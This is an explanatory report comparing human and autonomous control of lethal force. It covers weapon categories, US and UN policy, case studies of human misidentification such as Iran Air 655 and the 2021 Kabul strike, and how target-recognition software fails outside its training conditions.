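# Human control over lethal force compared with autonomy: errors, wrongdoing and accountability

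## The kinds of human control and what is being compared

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Governments, soldiers, lawyers and campaigners have argued for more than a decade over whether armed forces should use such weapons. Much of the argument is about whether fewer people would be wrongly killed if machines, rather than people, decided when to use lethal force.

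Two intuitions lie behind the usual answers. One is that machines are more consistent than people. A targeting program applies the same criteria to every target and does not get tired, frightened or angry. Soldiers do, and some kill the wrong people because of it. The other intuition is that people can step outside their instructions. A soldier ordered to fire on a vehicle can notice a child in the back seat and hold fire, even if no rule covers that case. A program has only the criteria its designers wrote or that it derived from data. Both intuitions can be right, since consistency helps most in situations the designers foresaw and independent judgment helps most in those they did not.

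Officials have made each of these arguments. President Trump's June 2026 order on artificial intelligence in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), starts from the premise that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". The UN human rights office has questioned whether machines can make the complex assessments that the law of war requires, as Anews reported in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Neither statement includes a measured error rate.

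### Three types of weapon

The standard definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the US Department of Defense, which in November 2012 defined it as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", as quoted at the time by the Federation of American Scientists. The definition depends on what the weapon does after activation, not on how it looks or how sophisticated its software is. A remotely piloted drone may leave every decision to its pilot, and some autonomous weapons use no artificial intelligence.

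A semi-autonomous weapon attacks each target only after a person approves it, an arrangement often called "human in the loop". With the American Javelin anti-tank missile, for example, the gunner finds a tank in the sight, locks the missile's seeker onto it and fires. Software then steers the missile to that tank while the gunner takes cover.

A supervised autonomous weapon ("human on the loop") attacks on its own unless a person watching it steps in. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy and other navies mount on warships, works this way in its automatic mode. A radar picks up an approaching object, a computer judges from the object's speed and course whether it threatens the ship, and the gun fires if it does, though sailors can stop it. Navies accept this because an incoming missile may leave the crew only seconds, too little time to approve each shot.

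The Israeli Harpy needs no supervision. It is a loitering munition, a small drone that carries a warhead and destroys itself along with its target. Its crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air-defence radars. The Harpy circles there, searches for radar signals of the types stored in its memory, and dives on the source of a matching signal. Nobody approves the specific target, and at launch the crew may not know which radar the weapon will hit, or when. There are other cases from other wars, including the one in Ukraine, but it is often unclear from public information how far a person took part in a given strike.

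The boundaries between the types are not always clear. The Department of Defense counts supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, and some systems have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, so an operator can change a system's category by turning a switch. The department's policy on autonomy excludes landmines, although they explode without anyone's approval. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, presented the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap that the Pentagon's push for AI has exposed.

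### What a person can control

"Human control" is an even looser term. A person can choose the target, as the Javelin gunner does, or approve a target that software has proposed. A person can also have the power to stop an attack that is about to happen or already under way, as the sailor beside the Phalanx does, or set limits beforehand, as the Harpy's crew does by deciding where and when to send it and against which types of radar. A government that promises to keep humans in control of lethal force may mean any of these.

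The kinds of human control differ in the mistakes they can prevent. An officer who sets limits beforehand can rule out whole classes of error, for instance by never launching the weapon towards a city, but cannot see a bus that drives into the area an hour later. An officer who approves each target might see the bus if the image shows it and there is time to look. Choosing a target also differs from approving one, though the two share a label. A gunner who has searched for a tank knows what else was in the field, while an officer who accepts an entry on a list knows only what the software displayed.

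American military doctrine may be moving from semi-autonomous to supervised autonomous operation. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of the US targeting doctrine without announcing it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a story carried by NDTV and based on Bloomberg's review of the revision, reports that the text describes a human as initiating actions in current practice but looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The text also says that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems", and that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. Asked for comment, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The two statements are compatible if the doctrine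 describes a possible future and the official was describing the present. The official's assurance also covered only AI, and a weapon can be autonomous without AI.

### Meaningful human control and the American alternative

Critics of autonomous weapons saw early on that having a human somewhere in the process guarantees little. A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on is formally in the loop. Article 36, a British disarmament group, therefore brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The phrase is used to demand that a person have enough information, time and power to decide on an attack. If any of these is missing, the control is nominal. For example, an operator may have a clear picture but only three seconds to study it, ten minutes but only a blurred dot on a screen, or superiors who punish every refusal.

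Proposals for a treaty now use the phrase "meaningful human control" to separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of civil society groups, wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. But nobody has settled how much information or time is enough for control to be meaningful, or at what stage a person must exercise it. Some autonomous weapons would meet the standard if careful limits set before launch were sufficient, but none would if a person had to assess each target. Defenders of the phrase can answer that the law of war already relies on words such as "feasible" and "excessive", which states and courts interpret case by case.

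The United States uses different words in its policy, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 edition. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government explained in 2018 that the appropriate level is not fixed and can vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even the function within a single weapon. "Judgment" covers the broader decision about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control of it. A commander who studies an area, finds no civilians in it and sends in a weapon like the Harpy can satisfy this standard without seeing the target.

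So the directive sets engineering requirements and a review procedure for autonomous weapons, but does not ban them. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. The weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other constraints its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator for further input. Operators must have an interface that distinguishes their actions from the machine's, and a clear procedure for switching functions off. Three senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

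Purely semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review. So are supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed drones against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they fire at materiel and not at people. The second exemption covers a Phalanx shooting down missiles, for example. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, and Congress has since asked to be told of each waiver.

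These rules may no longer be in force. In his memorandum of 5 June 2026, Trump ordered the Pentagon to issue an updated directive within 90 days, by 3 September, but no new text is confirmed. The January 2023 edition is the latest whose content is publicly known. The memorandum calls for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also for AI that is reliable, robust and controllable. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that weakening the safeguards would risk friendly-fire incidents and civilian deaths, and that adversaries might try to trigger such incidents in hastily fielded systems. He also asked whether the Pentagon office for autonomous warfare had any staff dedicated to civilian harm.

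Other members of Congress want to put the standard into law, where a defense secretary could not rewrite it. The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (Kelly, 2026) would require human judgment whenever the department's autonomous weapons use force. The Arms Control Association reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that a Senate panel has also approved rules on the subject. The association also described a dispute from February and March 2026, when the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI developer Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract terms that kept its models out of fully autonomous weapons.

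### Four measures that the debate runs together

Someone who claims that machines would do better than people, or worse, may be talking about any of four things.

The first is the average error rate, meaning the share of attacks that hit something other than a lawful target in the conditions where the weapon normally operates. A weapon that hardly ever fires will score well on this measure, so a fair test also counts the lawful targets that the weapon and the humans each did not attack. The result also depends on whether the weapon is compared with a frightened nineteen-year-old at a checkpoint, a drone crew with hours of video, or an officer checking a computer's suggestions. In the officer's case, the error rate is that of a person and a machine working together.

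Worst-case damage, which can differ greatly from the average, depends on what happens when a weapon fails, how many wrong targets it strikes, and how soon anyone can stop it. Suppose, as an invented example, that soldiers hit a wrong target in 3 of every 100 attacks, and an autonomous weapon does so in 1 of every 100 under the conditions it was built for. Over 1,000 attacks, that makes 30 wrongful strikes by soldiers and 10 by autonomous weapons. Now suppose that the weapons, which all run the same software, occasionally meet a situation nobody foresaw and together strike 25 wrong targets before someone switches them off. If this happens once in 1,000 attacks, the weapons' total rises to 35, more than the soldiers' 30. If it happens once in 10,000 attacks, the weapons make 125 wrongful strikes and the soldiers 300.

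The autonomous weapon causes less total harm only if its rare failures do less harm than the 20 errors it avoids per 1,000 attacks. A trial in ordinary conditions measures the 1 per cent error rate but gives almost no information about the rare failures. Trump's memorandum distinguishes reliability, which means performing as required "under given conditions", from robustness, which extends to performance "outside intended operating conditions". People can also fail together, for instance when one piece of bad intelligence sends a whole unit to the wrong house. The comparison therefore depends on how often such failures occur on each side and on each weapon's damage potential, meaning the harm it can do before a person corrects or stops it.

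Neither figure includes deliberate wrongdoing. A soldier who shoots a prisoner has usually identified the prisoner correctly, so a study of misidentification would miss the crime. The argument for machines here is that a program has no desire for revenge, and the argument against them is that a machine will not refuse, on grounds of conscience, a commander's order to carry out a massacre.

Finally, accountability is whether a person or a state has to explain a wrongful killing and be punished or pay compensation for it. It can vary even when everything else is equal. An autonomous weapon might make fewer mistakes than a soldier who could easily be put on trial, yet leave a bereaved family with nobody they could fairly hold responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

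Human error still affects all of these measures when a weapon is autonomous. The Department of Defense's 2012 list of possible causes of failure in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons began with human error and failures in human-machine interaction, followed by malfunctions, lost communications, coding errors and enemy cyberattacks. With an autonomous weapon, more of the human errors happen earlier, when engineers write the target criteria and planners decide where to send it.

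### The legal duties and the positions of states

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already applies to autonomous weapons and defines what counts as a wrongful attack. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan and carry out attacks to do everything feasible to verify their targets and spare civilians, and to call off an attack once it becomes clear that it would be unlawful.

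These duties require different abilities. Recognising a tank depends largely on perception, which engineers can test against labelled images. Proportionality requires someone to weigh a military gain against expected deaths, and both can change within the hour. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of this body of law, has said that users will struggle to comply with the rules that protect civilians if they cannot foresee and limit a weapon's effects.

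States have discussed whether to add new rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. At its Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, the parties gave a group of governmental experts two years to draft an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend what legal force it should have. The instrument could become a binding protocol, but the mandate does not guarantee this. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relayed the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" and that the parties settled on "develop".

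UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026. Around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, and seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) formally proposed opening negotiations. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach. The United States and Russia have long maintained that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, and the United States has preferred non-binding commitments such as its February 2023 political declaration on military AI. Each of the three opponents could block a text on its own, because the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus.

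The ICRC regretted the outcome and, according to Anews, urged states to adopt a binding instrument that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target humans, and restrict all others. It pointed to the 163 states that had backed negotiations the month before in a UN General Assembly committee. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a 3 December post on its law and policy blog, also addressed the ban on weapons that target people. Under the ICRC's proposal, a Harpy that targets radars might remain lawful with restrictions on its use, but a similar weapon that targeted soldiers would be illegal however rarely it made mistakes.

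## How people misidentify targets

Misidentification means mistaking a civilian, a friendly force or a protected object, such as a hospital, for a lawful target. It differs from collateral damage, in which an attacker hits the intended target and also harms civilians near it. Lewis and Ilachinski observe in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) that a precision-guided munition does not protect civilians whom the attacker has mistaken for a military target.

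### Where a targeting decision goes wrong

Before firing, a person has usually sensed something, formed a belief about what it is, looked for confirmation, and made a decision with little time left. A mistake can occur at any step, and later steps tend not to correct an early one. Larry Lewis, who has spent years analysing military incidents for the US government, described several such mistakes in a 2018 report for the research organisation CNA.

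On 15 May 2011, American soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province, Afghanistan, saw four people digging and moving rocks on the next ridge. One seemed to have a weapon slung over their back. None wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men. The enemy had attacked the post every day for a week, and the commander approved an attack in self-defence. The people on the ridge were girls cutting grass for their animals. The metal objects they carried were sickles, and they had taken off their scarves to carry the grass. The attack killed one girl and wounded four others, and all five were between 6 and 17 years old. The soldiers had seen real objects and movements but interpreted them according to what they expected to find.

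People can misidentify a target even after checking. Near Basra in March 2003, two American A-10 pilots saw orange objects on a column of vehicles and wondered whether they were panels marking friendly forces. They asked their controller, who wrongly told them that no friendly forces were near. The pilots then decided that the objects were rockets, which they had expected to see, and attacked. The vehicles were British, and the attack killed one soldier and wounded four.

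In Uruzgan province in February 2010, correct information did not reach the troops who needed it. The crew of a Predator drone watched a small convoy for about three and a half hours. Imagery analysts at another site watched the same video and told the crew that they saw children. The analysts had no direct line to the American troops on the ground, who had to decide whether to attack and never learned of the children. The drone crew generally made the convoy sound more threatening to the troops than the analysts had reported. Helicopters fired on the vehicles as an immediate threat, although the convoy had driven about 12 kilometres away from the troops. The pilots stopped when they saw people in the bright clothing that Afghan women wear. The attack caused 23 civilian casualties.

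Time pressure makes all of this worse because waiting can be dangerous. On 12 February 2010, minutes after a bomb and gunfire had hit an Afghan army vehicle, US snipers shot a man who climbed out of a ditch with something in his hand. If it was a rifle, stopping to ask one more question might have meant losing a colleague. Afghan police posted with the sniper team recognised the man as a local farmer only after he was dead.

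### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight across the Persian Gulf to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and recorded, second by second, the sensor data and the buttons its operators pressed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, could therefore compare the recordings with the crew's testimony (US Department of Defense, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, 1988).

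The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airlines and the Iranian military. One of the ship's two guns was out of action, and the ship was turning hard at 30 knots to aim the other. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas. The year before, an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked another American warship, the *Stark*.

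Warships send out radio queries, and an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Military aircraft use Mode II codes, while both civilian and military aircraft use Mode III. The error began about three minutes after take-off, when the sailor in charge of identification reported a Mode II code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, which the airliner had not sent. He had selected the plane on his screen, but for almost 90 seconds the separate device on which he read the codes kept listening for replies from the area of the airfield. Radio signals travelled unusually far that day, and Fogarty concluded that the code could have come from a military aircraft parked on the ground.

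Most of the crew in the ship's combat centre now took the plane for an F-14. The identification supervisor had checked the airline timetable, but Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late. One officer told the captain, Will Rogers, that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to show that he had heard. The ship broadcast repeated warnings, but the airliner's pilot, busy with the climb and with air traffic control, was probably not listening on the emergency frequency. Rogers had announced that he would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the plane turned away. When it reached that distance he held fire, because the ship had detected no emissions from a fighter's radar.

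When the plane was about 15 nautical miles away, a petty officer began to report that it was descending, and toward the end he was shouting. His own console showed a steady climb. The officer who advised Rogers on air defence passed the report on without looking at the console in front of him, which showed the same climb, and later explained that he "had no reason to doubt them". The large screens Rogers was watching could not display altitude. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

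| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder code | Mode III only, from take-off to impact | A Mode II code linked to Iranian F-14s |
| Altitude at launch | About 12,950 feet, climbing | About 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed at launch | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Course | Inside its 20-mile-wide airway, 3.37 nautical miles from the centre line | Veering out of its route into an attack |

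One sailor's figure of 7,800 feet was a real altitude reading, but it came from 33 seconds after the first missile hit, when the airliner was falling towards the sea.

Fogarty asked a navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the gap between the recordings and the testimony. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who is convinced that a certain story is unfolding may reject conflicting information and misperceive the rest, so that everything seems to fit. Fogarty described the petty officer's reports as an "unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario". The petty officer was sure that an F-14 was attacking, and he would have expected an attacking aircraft to dive.

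This interpretation came from specialists who reached Bahrain only after the hearings had ended. Fogarty also considered a more ordinary explanation, that the petty officer confused altitude with range, or read out only ranges, which his listeners took for altitudes. The range was in fact falling. But this mistake would not explain why three other crew members backed up the report, or why a senior officer with the correct figure in front of him did not look at it.

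In opinions that the US Department of Defense published together, the officials who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the ship's data system alone. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, said the last report of a descent may have been "pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive. He argued that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack, and that Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft.

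The frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles to the east, was tracking the same plane. Its captain saw that the plane was at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat, and two of his crew recalled thinking it was a pilgrimage flight. This is some evidence that a calmer crew could have read the situation correctly. But the plane was not flying at the *Sides*, and one of the captain's reasons was the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, so he might have dismissed a real F-14 too.

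Nobody was punished. Fogarty recommended no discipline, and Crist then sent the air-defence officer a non-punitive letter of censure for not making sure his information was accurate. Crowe objected to the letter, and the defence secretary had it withdrawn. In the first days, Crowe had given the public the crew's version, saying that the plane was diving, flying at more than 500 miles per hour and outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The United States later paid the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability, according to The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents.

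Warship crews still make this kind of mistake. In December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg*, which also carries Aegis, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after its crew mistook the jet for an incoming missile. Both aviators ejected and survived.

### The Kabul drone strike

The crew of the *Vincennes* had seven minutes to identify their target, while the Americans who killed ten civilians in Kabul on 29 August 2021 had eight hours. Three days earlier, during the evacuation of the city, an attack at the airport had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians, and intelligence reports warned of more attacks. A US strike cell in Qatar followed a car through Kabul and, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, made a series of assumptions about it. A drone then destroyed the car with a Hellfire missile, killing three men and seven children.

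The New York Times later reconstructed the driver's day from video and interviews. He was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. The stops that had looked like preparations for an attack were part of his working day, and the heavy containers he and his colleagues loaded into the car held water.

The official inquiry, the US Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021; CIVCAS means civilian casualties), drew on sworn interviews with 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. Only a one-page summary is public, and it does not list the individual misreadings. The inspector general concluded that those involved sincerely believed there was an imminent threat, that neither the car nor its driver posed one, and that they had also misjudged who was in the target area. He blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication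 breakdowns" and found no violation of law. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out and overweight evidence for what one already believes. Footage did contain contrary evidence, showing a child at the scene minutes before the strike, as Cooper and Schmitt (2021) reported in the New York Times.

Watching a driver for eight hours can make confirmation bias worse. If a bomber and an aid worker are equally likely to stop at an office, pick up a passenger or load a container, then seeing the driver do these things, however many times, should not change the odds that he is a bomber. An observer who counts each one as slight evidence that he is will be nearly certain by the end of the day, and will feel that the certainty rests on long and careful surveillance. More time helps only if observers use it to look for evidence that would distinguish a bomber from an aid worker.

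US military leaders continued to misidentify the car after the missile hit it. The next day, a general told reporters that the car had been a known threat from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, and that there had been a significant secondary explosion, as one would expect from a car bomb (Rev, *Pentagon John Kirby & Hank Taylor Press Briefing Transcript August 30*, 2021). General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the strike appeared to have been "righteous". The Pentagon did not admit the mistake until a week after the New York Times published its findings. General Kenneth McKenzie, who was in charge of US forces in the region, apologised and said the United States was considering payments to the family (PBS NewsHour, *Pentagon admits to civilian deaths in Kabul strike*).

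The inspector general left commanders to decide whether to discipline anyone. PBS NewsHour's *How negligence, systemic issues lead to civilian casualties from U.S. airstrikes* noted that the military held nobody accountable. Both inquiries ended without punishment for much the same reason. The investigators judged the decisions by what the people involved believed at the time, and those beliefs were sincere.

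### How common misidentification is

Single cases do not show how often people misidentify targets. The best-known aggregate figure comes from Lewis, who found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan, making it as important a cause as collateral damage. CNA does not give the number of incidents or the years behind this figure, but Lewis and Ilachinski report that its researchers have collected, over the years, material on several thousand incidents of civilian harm.

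Misidentification can cause half of the casualties without occurring in half of the attacks. If it accounts for 50 of 100 casualties, the troops may have carried out 500 attacks or 50,000, and their error rate would be a hundred times higher in the first case. The same caution applies to fratricide. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, friendly fire caused 19 of 109 US casualties, or 17 per cent. That share would have been lower if the Iraqi army had fought better, even if American troops had made the same number of mistakes.

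Lewis also compared drones with crewed aircraft, using classified data on air strikes in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011, according to emptywheel. Duck of Minerva (2014), a political science blog, quotes his study as finding that an attack by a drone was ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties than one by a crewed aircraft. People made the decisions in both cases, since these drones were remotely piloted. The cause of the difference is unclear, because drones and crewed aircraft may have flown different missions. But the finding is evidence against the assumption that long surveillance and a crew in no personal danger are enough to prevent mistakes.

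The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of 103 air strikes in northern Iraq for the New York Times Magazine in 2017. They found that one strike in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the US-led coalition acknowledged. This is a rate per strike, unlike Lewis's share, but it includes strikes that killed civilians for any reason and comes from a few areas in one country. Khan later obtained more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. The military attributed only 4 per cent of the cases to misidentification. At the sites Khan and her colleagues visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17 per cent of the incidents and accounted for nearly a third of the dead and injured.

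If analysts mistake a family for fighters on a video, investigators who rely on the same video may well make the same mistake. *Mistakes in War* (2024), a legal study, lists over-reliance on inadequate footage among the faults of US casualty investigations. The public database that the United States kept for Afghanistan also omitted at least 456 air strikes in 2016, according to Small Wars Journal. Official counts of human error are therefore probably too low, so a machine that errs more often than the official human rate might still err less often than people actually do. Nobody knows the real human rate, because neither the true number of misidentifications nor the number of correct decisions not to fire is recorded.

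### Whether human error favours autonomy

The legal scholar Heller argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that critics of such weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well and keeps his emotions in check. He writes that real soldiers are nothing like that, and that because sensors and AI are improving quickly, autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law of war better than people do. The first half of this argument, about human soldiers, is well supported. At the UN talks in 2017, one observer worried that a machine could not tell when an apparent attacker was mentally ill. Lewis points out that soldiers in Afghanistan could not always tell either, and killed several such people.

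In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, former US Army Ranger Ray Ramos (2026) describes a mistake he made during a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. His platoon had been fighting for twenty hours. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, and one of them nearly lost his sight.

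Ramos concedes that software might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. He also accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace. But he wants people to keep making lethal decisions in close combat on the ground, where a child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. He argues that a computer compares such a scene with statistical patterns, whereas a soldier infers intent from context and social cues.

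His story does not quite support this. Ramos had the context, the experience and the trusted colleagues, and his judgment still failed. His story supports a narrower claim about responsibility, since he told his commander at once that the decision had been his. His list of suitable environments is also too broad. An environment is easy for a machine when few civilians are in it, but many civilians were flying over the Gulf. The *Vincennes* was at sea, watching an aircraft in a marked airway. Eighteen commercial air routes crossed the Gulf and covered at least half of its navigable waters, and more than 1,700 airliners passed through one regional control centre in a week.

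Human error is a reason to prefer autonomy only if the machine would have had better information than the people, or would have used the same information better. In the case of Iran Air 655, a program that took the altitude straight from the radar track would have used the altitude data better, because it would not have mistakenly shown the plane descending. But it would also have needed a rule for when to fire. The ship's crew had labelled the plane "unknown, assumed enemy" as it left the coast, and it was heading for the ship and answered no warnings. A program that fired on those criteria at 20 nautical miles would have destroyed the airliner more than a minute before Rogers did.

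A rule that also required the aircraft to be descending would have spared the airliner, but also any real attacker that did not dive. Fogarty considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft was not hostile, while Crowe thought a climbing plane could still be dangerous. Engineers would have had to settle that disagreement in advance for every aircraft the ship might meet.

In Kabul, the main problem was the information. An autonomous weapon given the same intelligence would have looked for the same car, and no camera could have shown what was inside a closed container. Software might still have spotted the child. Lewis and Ilachinski suggest automatic alerts for when civilians enter the target area, and for when the people watching lose a suspect's car and unknowingly follow someone else's. They applied these ideas to one strike in Afghanistan and concluded that such tools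 could possibly have averted the harm.

These tools advise a person, so they are an argument for giving decision-makers better software, not for removing them. The tools also carry a risk of automation bias, because an officer may come to treat the absence of an alert as proof that no civilians are there. In Uruzgan, even less technology would have been needed, because the analysts had already seen the children and lacked only a direct line to the troops.

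People can also get better at identifying targets. In 2009, after a series of deadly incidents, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan changed how it prepared operations. Planners placed snipers in advance so that troops would need fewer bombs, and intelligence staff studied normal daily life in an area so that soldiers would be less likely to mistake it for hostile activity. The changes left soldiers with fewer decisions to make under pressure. Civilian casualties caused by the force fell, and Lewis found no apparent harm to its missions and no increase in its own losses. An autonomous weapon should therefore be compared with troops prepared in this way, as well as with the crew of the *Vincennes*.

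## How automated targeting fails in conditions it was not built for

The crew of the *Vincennes* misread accurate data because they expected an attack. Automated targeting tends instead to fail in conditions its designers did not plan for. They must decide in advance which features of the data should count, or let a program derive them from examples, and those features may not suit a new place, season or enemy. Engineers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the data a system receives in use and the data used to build and test it. They call a system brittle if it works well in the conditions it was designed for and fails badly outside them.

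### From sensor data to a decision

A target recogniser is software that labels objects. Its input is a grid of numbers, which record brightness for a camera and echo strength for a radar. Simple recognisers compare the input with stored patterns, as the Harpy does with radar signals. Most newer ones use a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers. Engineers give it thousands of images that people have labelled "tank", "truck" or "bus", and a training procedure adjusts the numbers until the network's labels mostly match the human ones.

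The network calculates a score for each label when it processes a new image. Designers usually scale the scores to add up to 100 per cent and choose a threshold, so that the system reports a tank only if "tank" scores, for example, 90 per cent or more. With a lower threshold, the system finds more tanks but raises more false alarms. Once a score passes the threshold, a semi-autonomous weapon proposes the target to a person, while an autonomous weapon may attack without human approval.

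The Pentagon's Maven system is semi-autonomous. Its vision models find and label potential targets in live satellite or drone video, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 army exercise in North Carolina in which the software scanned satellite pictures and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

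A network's score of 90 per cent reflects how the image compares with the training examples, not a 90 per cent chance of being right. If a network has labels for ten types of vehicle and is shown an eleventh, the scores for the ten still add up to 100 per cent, and one of them may score far higher than the rest.

Test accuracy can also mislead. Engineers usually test a network on labelled images held back from training, so the test images come from the same places and sensors as the training images. A high score shows only that the network can label similar images. It may do so without recognising the vehicle, because training favours any clue that separates the labels.

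Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how strong such clues can be. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) forms images of the ground by day or night and in any weather. Researchers have tested SAR recognisers for more than 25 years on MSTAR, a public set of images of ten military vehicles. Shaya's network identified the right vehicle in 99.1 per cent of the test images. Shaya then blanked out the vehicles, leaving only a strip of ground 16 pixels wide around the edge of each image, and retrained the network. It still identified the right vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing, because the ground differed from one type of vehicle to another.

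### How far accuracy falls

In the best-known military example of brittleness, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force in December 2021 described an experimental target-recognition system that had worked well in ideal conditions. It first used data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Engineers then gave it data from a different sensor, which looked almost straight down for several missiles. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the system was then right about 25 per cent of the time, while its confidence was 90 per cent. A confidence threshold would have given little protection, because the wrong answers also had high scores. Simpson blamed the training data. However, he was speaking from memory about one test and did not say how many trials it involved.

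Air Force Times recounts Pentagon data on Maven that Bloomberg published in 2024. The system identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. The article gives no figure for analysts in the same conditions. People also see less in fog, so it is unclear how much of their lead analysts keep when visibility is poor. The figures are also old, and the Pentagon has since made Maven a permanent programme.

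*ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a set of radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, which a Chinese team recorded from drones in five kinds of terrain. In the paper's tests, the best network identified 96.4 per cent of the vehicles correctly when the training and test images came from the same mixture of terrain. The team then trained ten networks only on images from sandstone and bare soil, and tested them on images from a city, a factory and woodland. These networks' accuracy ranged from 12.9 to 33.6 per cent.

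Shaya repeated this test with another network, whose accuracy fell from 96.8 per cent on familiar ground to 22.8 per cent on new ground. When Shaya trained and tested the network on images that showed only the vehicle, its accuracy on new ground rose to 30.8 per cent. The background had therefore caused part of the loss, because it helped the network on familiar ground but led to errors elsewhere. Most of the loss remained without the background, so the vehicles themselves must also have looked different in the radar images, for example because trees and buildings partly hid them.

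Viewing angle also affects recognition. The survey *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) explains that even a small change can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect radar most strongly. In Shaya's experiments, networks scored 57 per cent on average when the radar's downward angle differed by 15 degrees from the nearest angle in the training data, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees.

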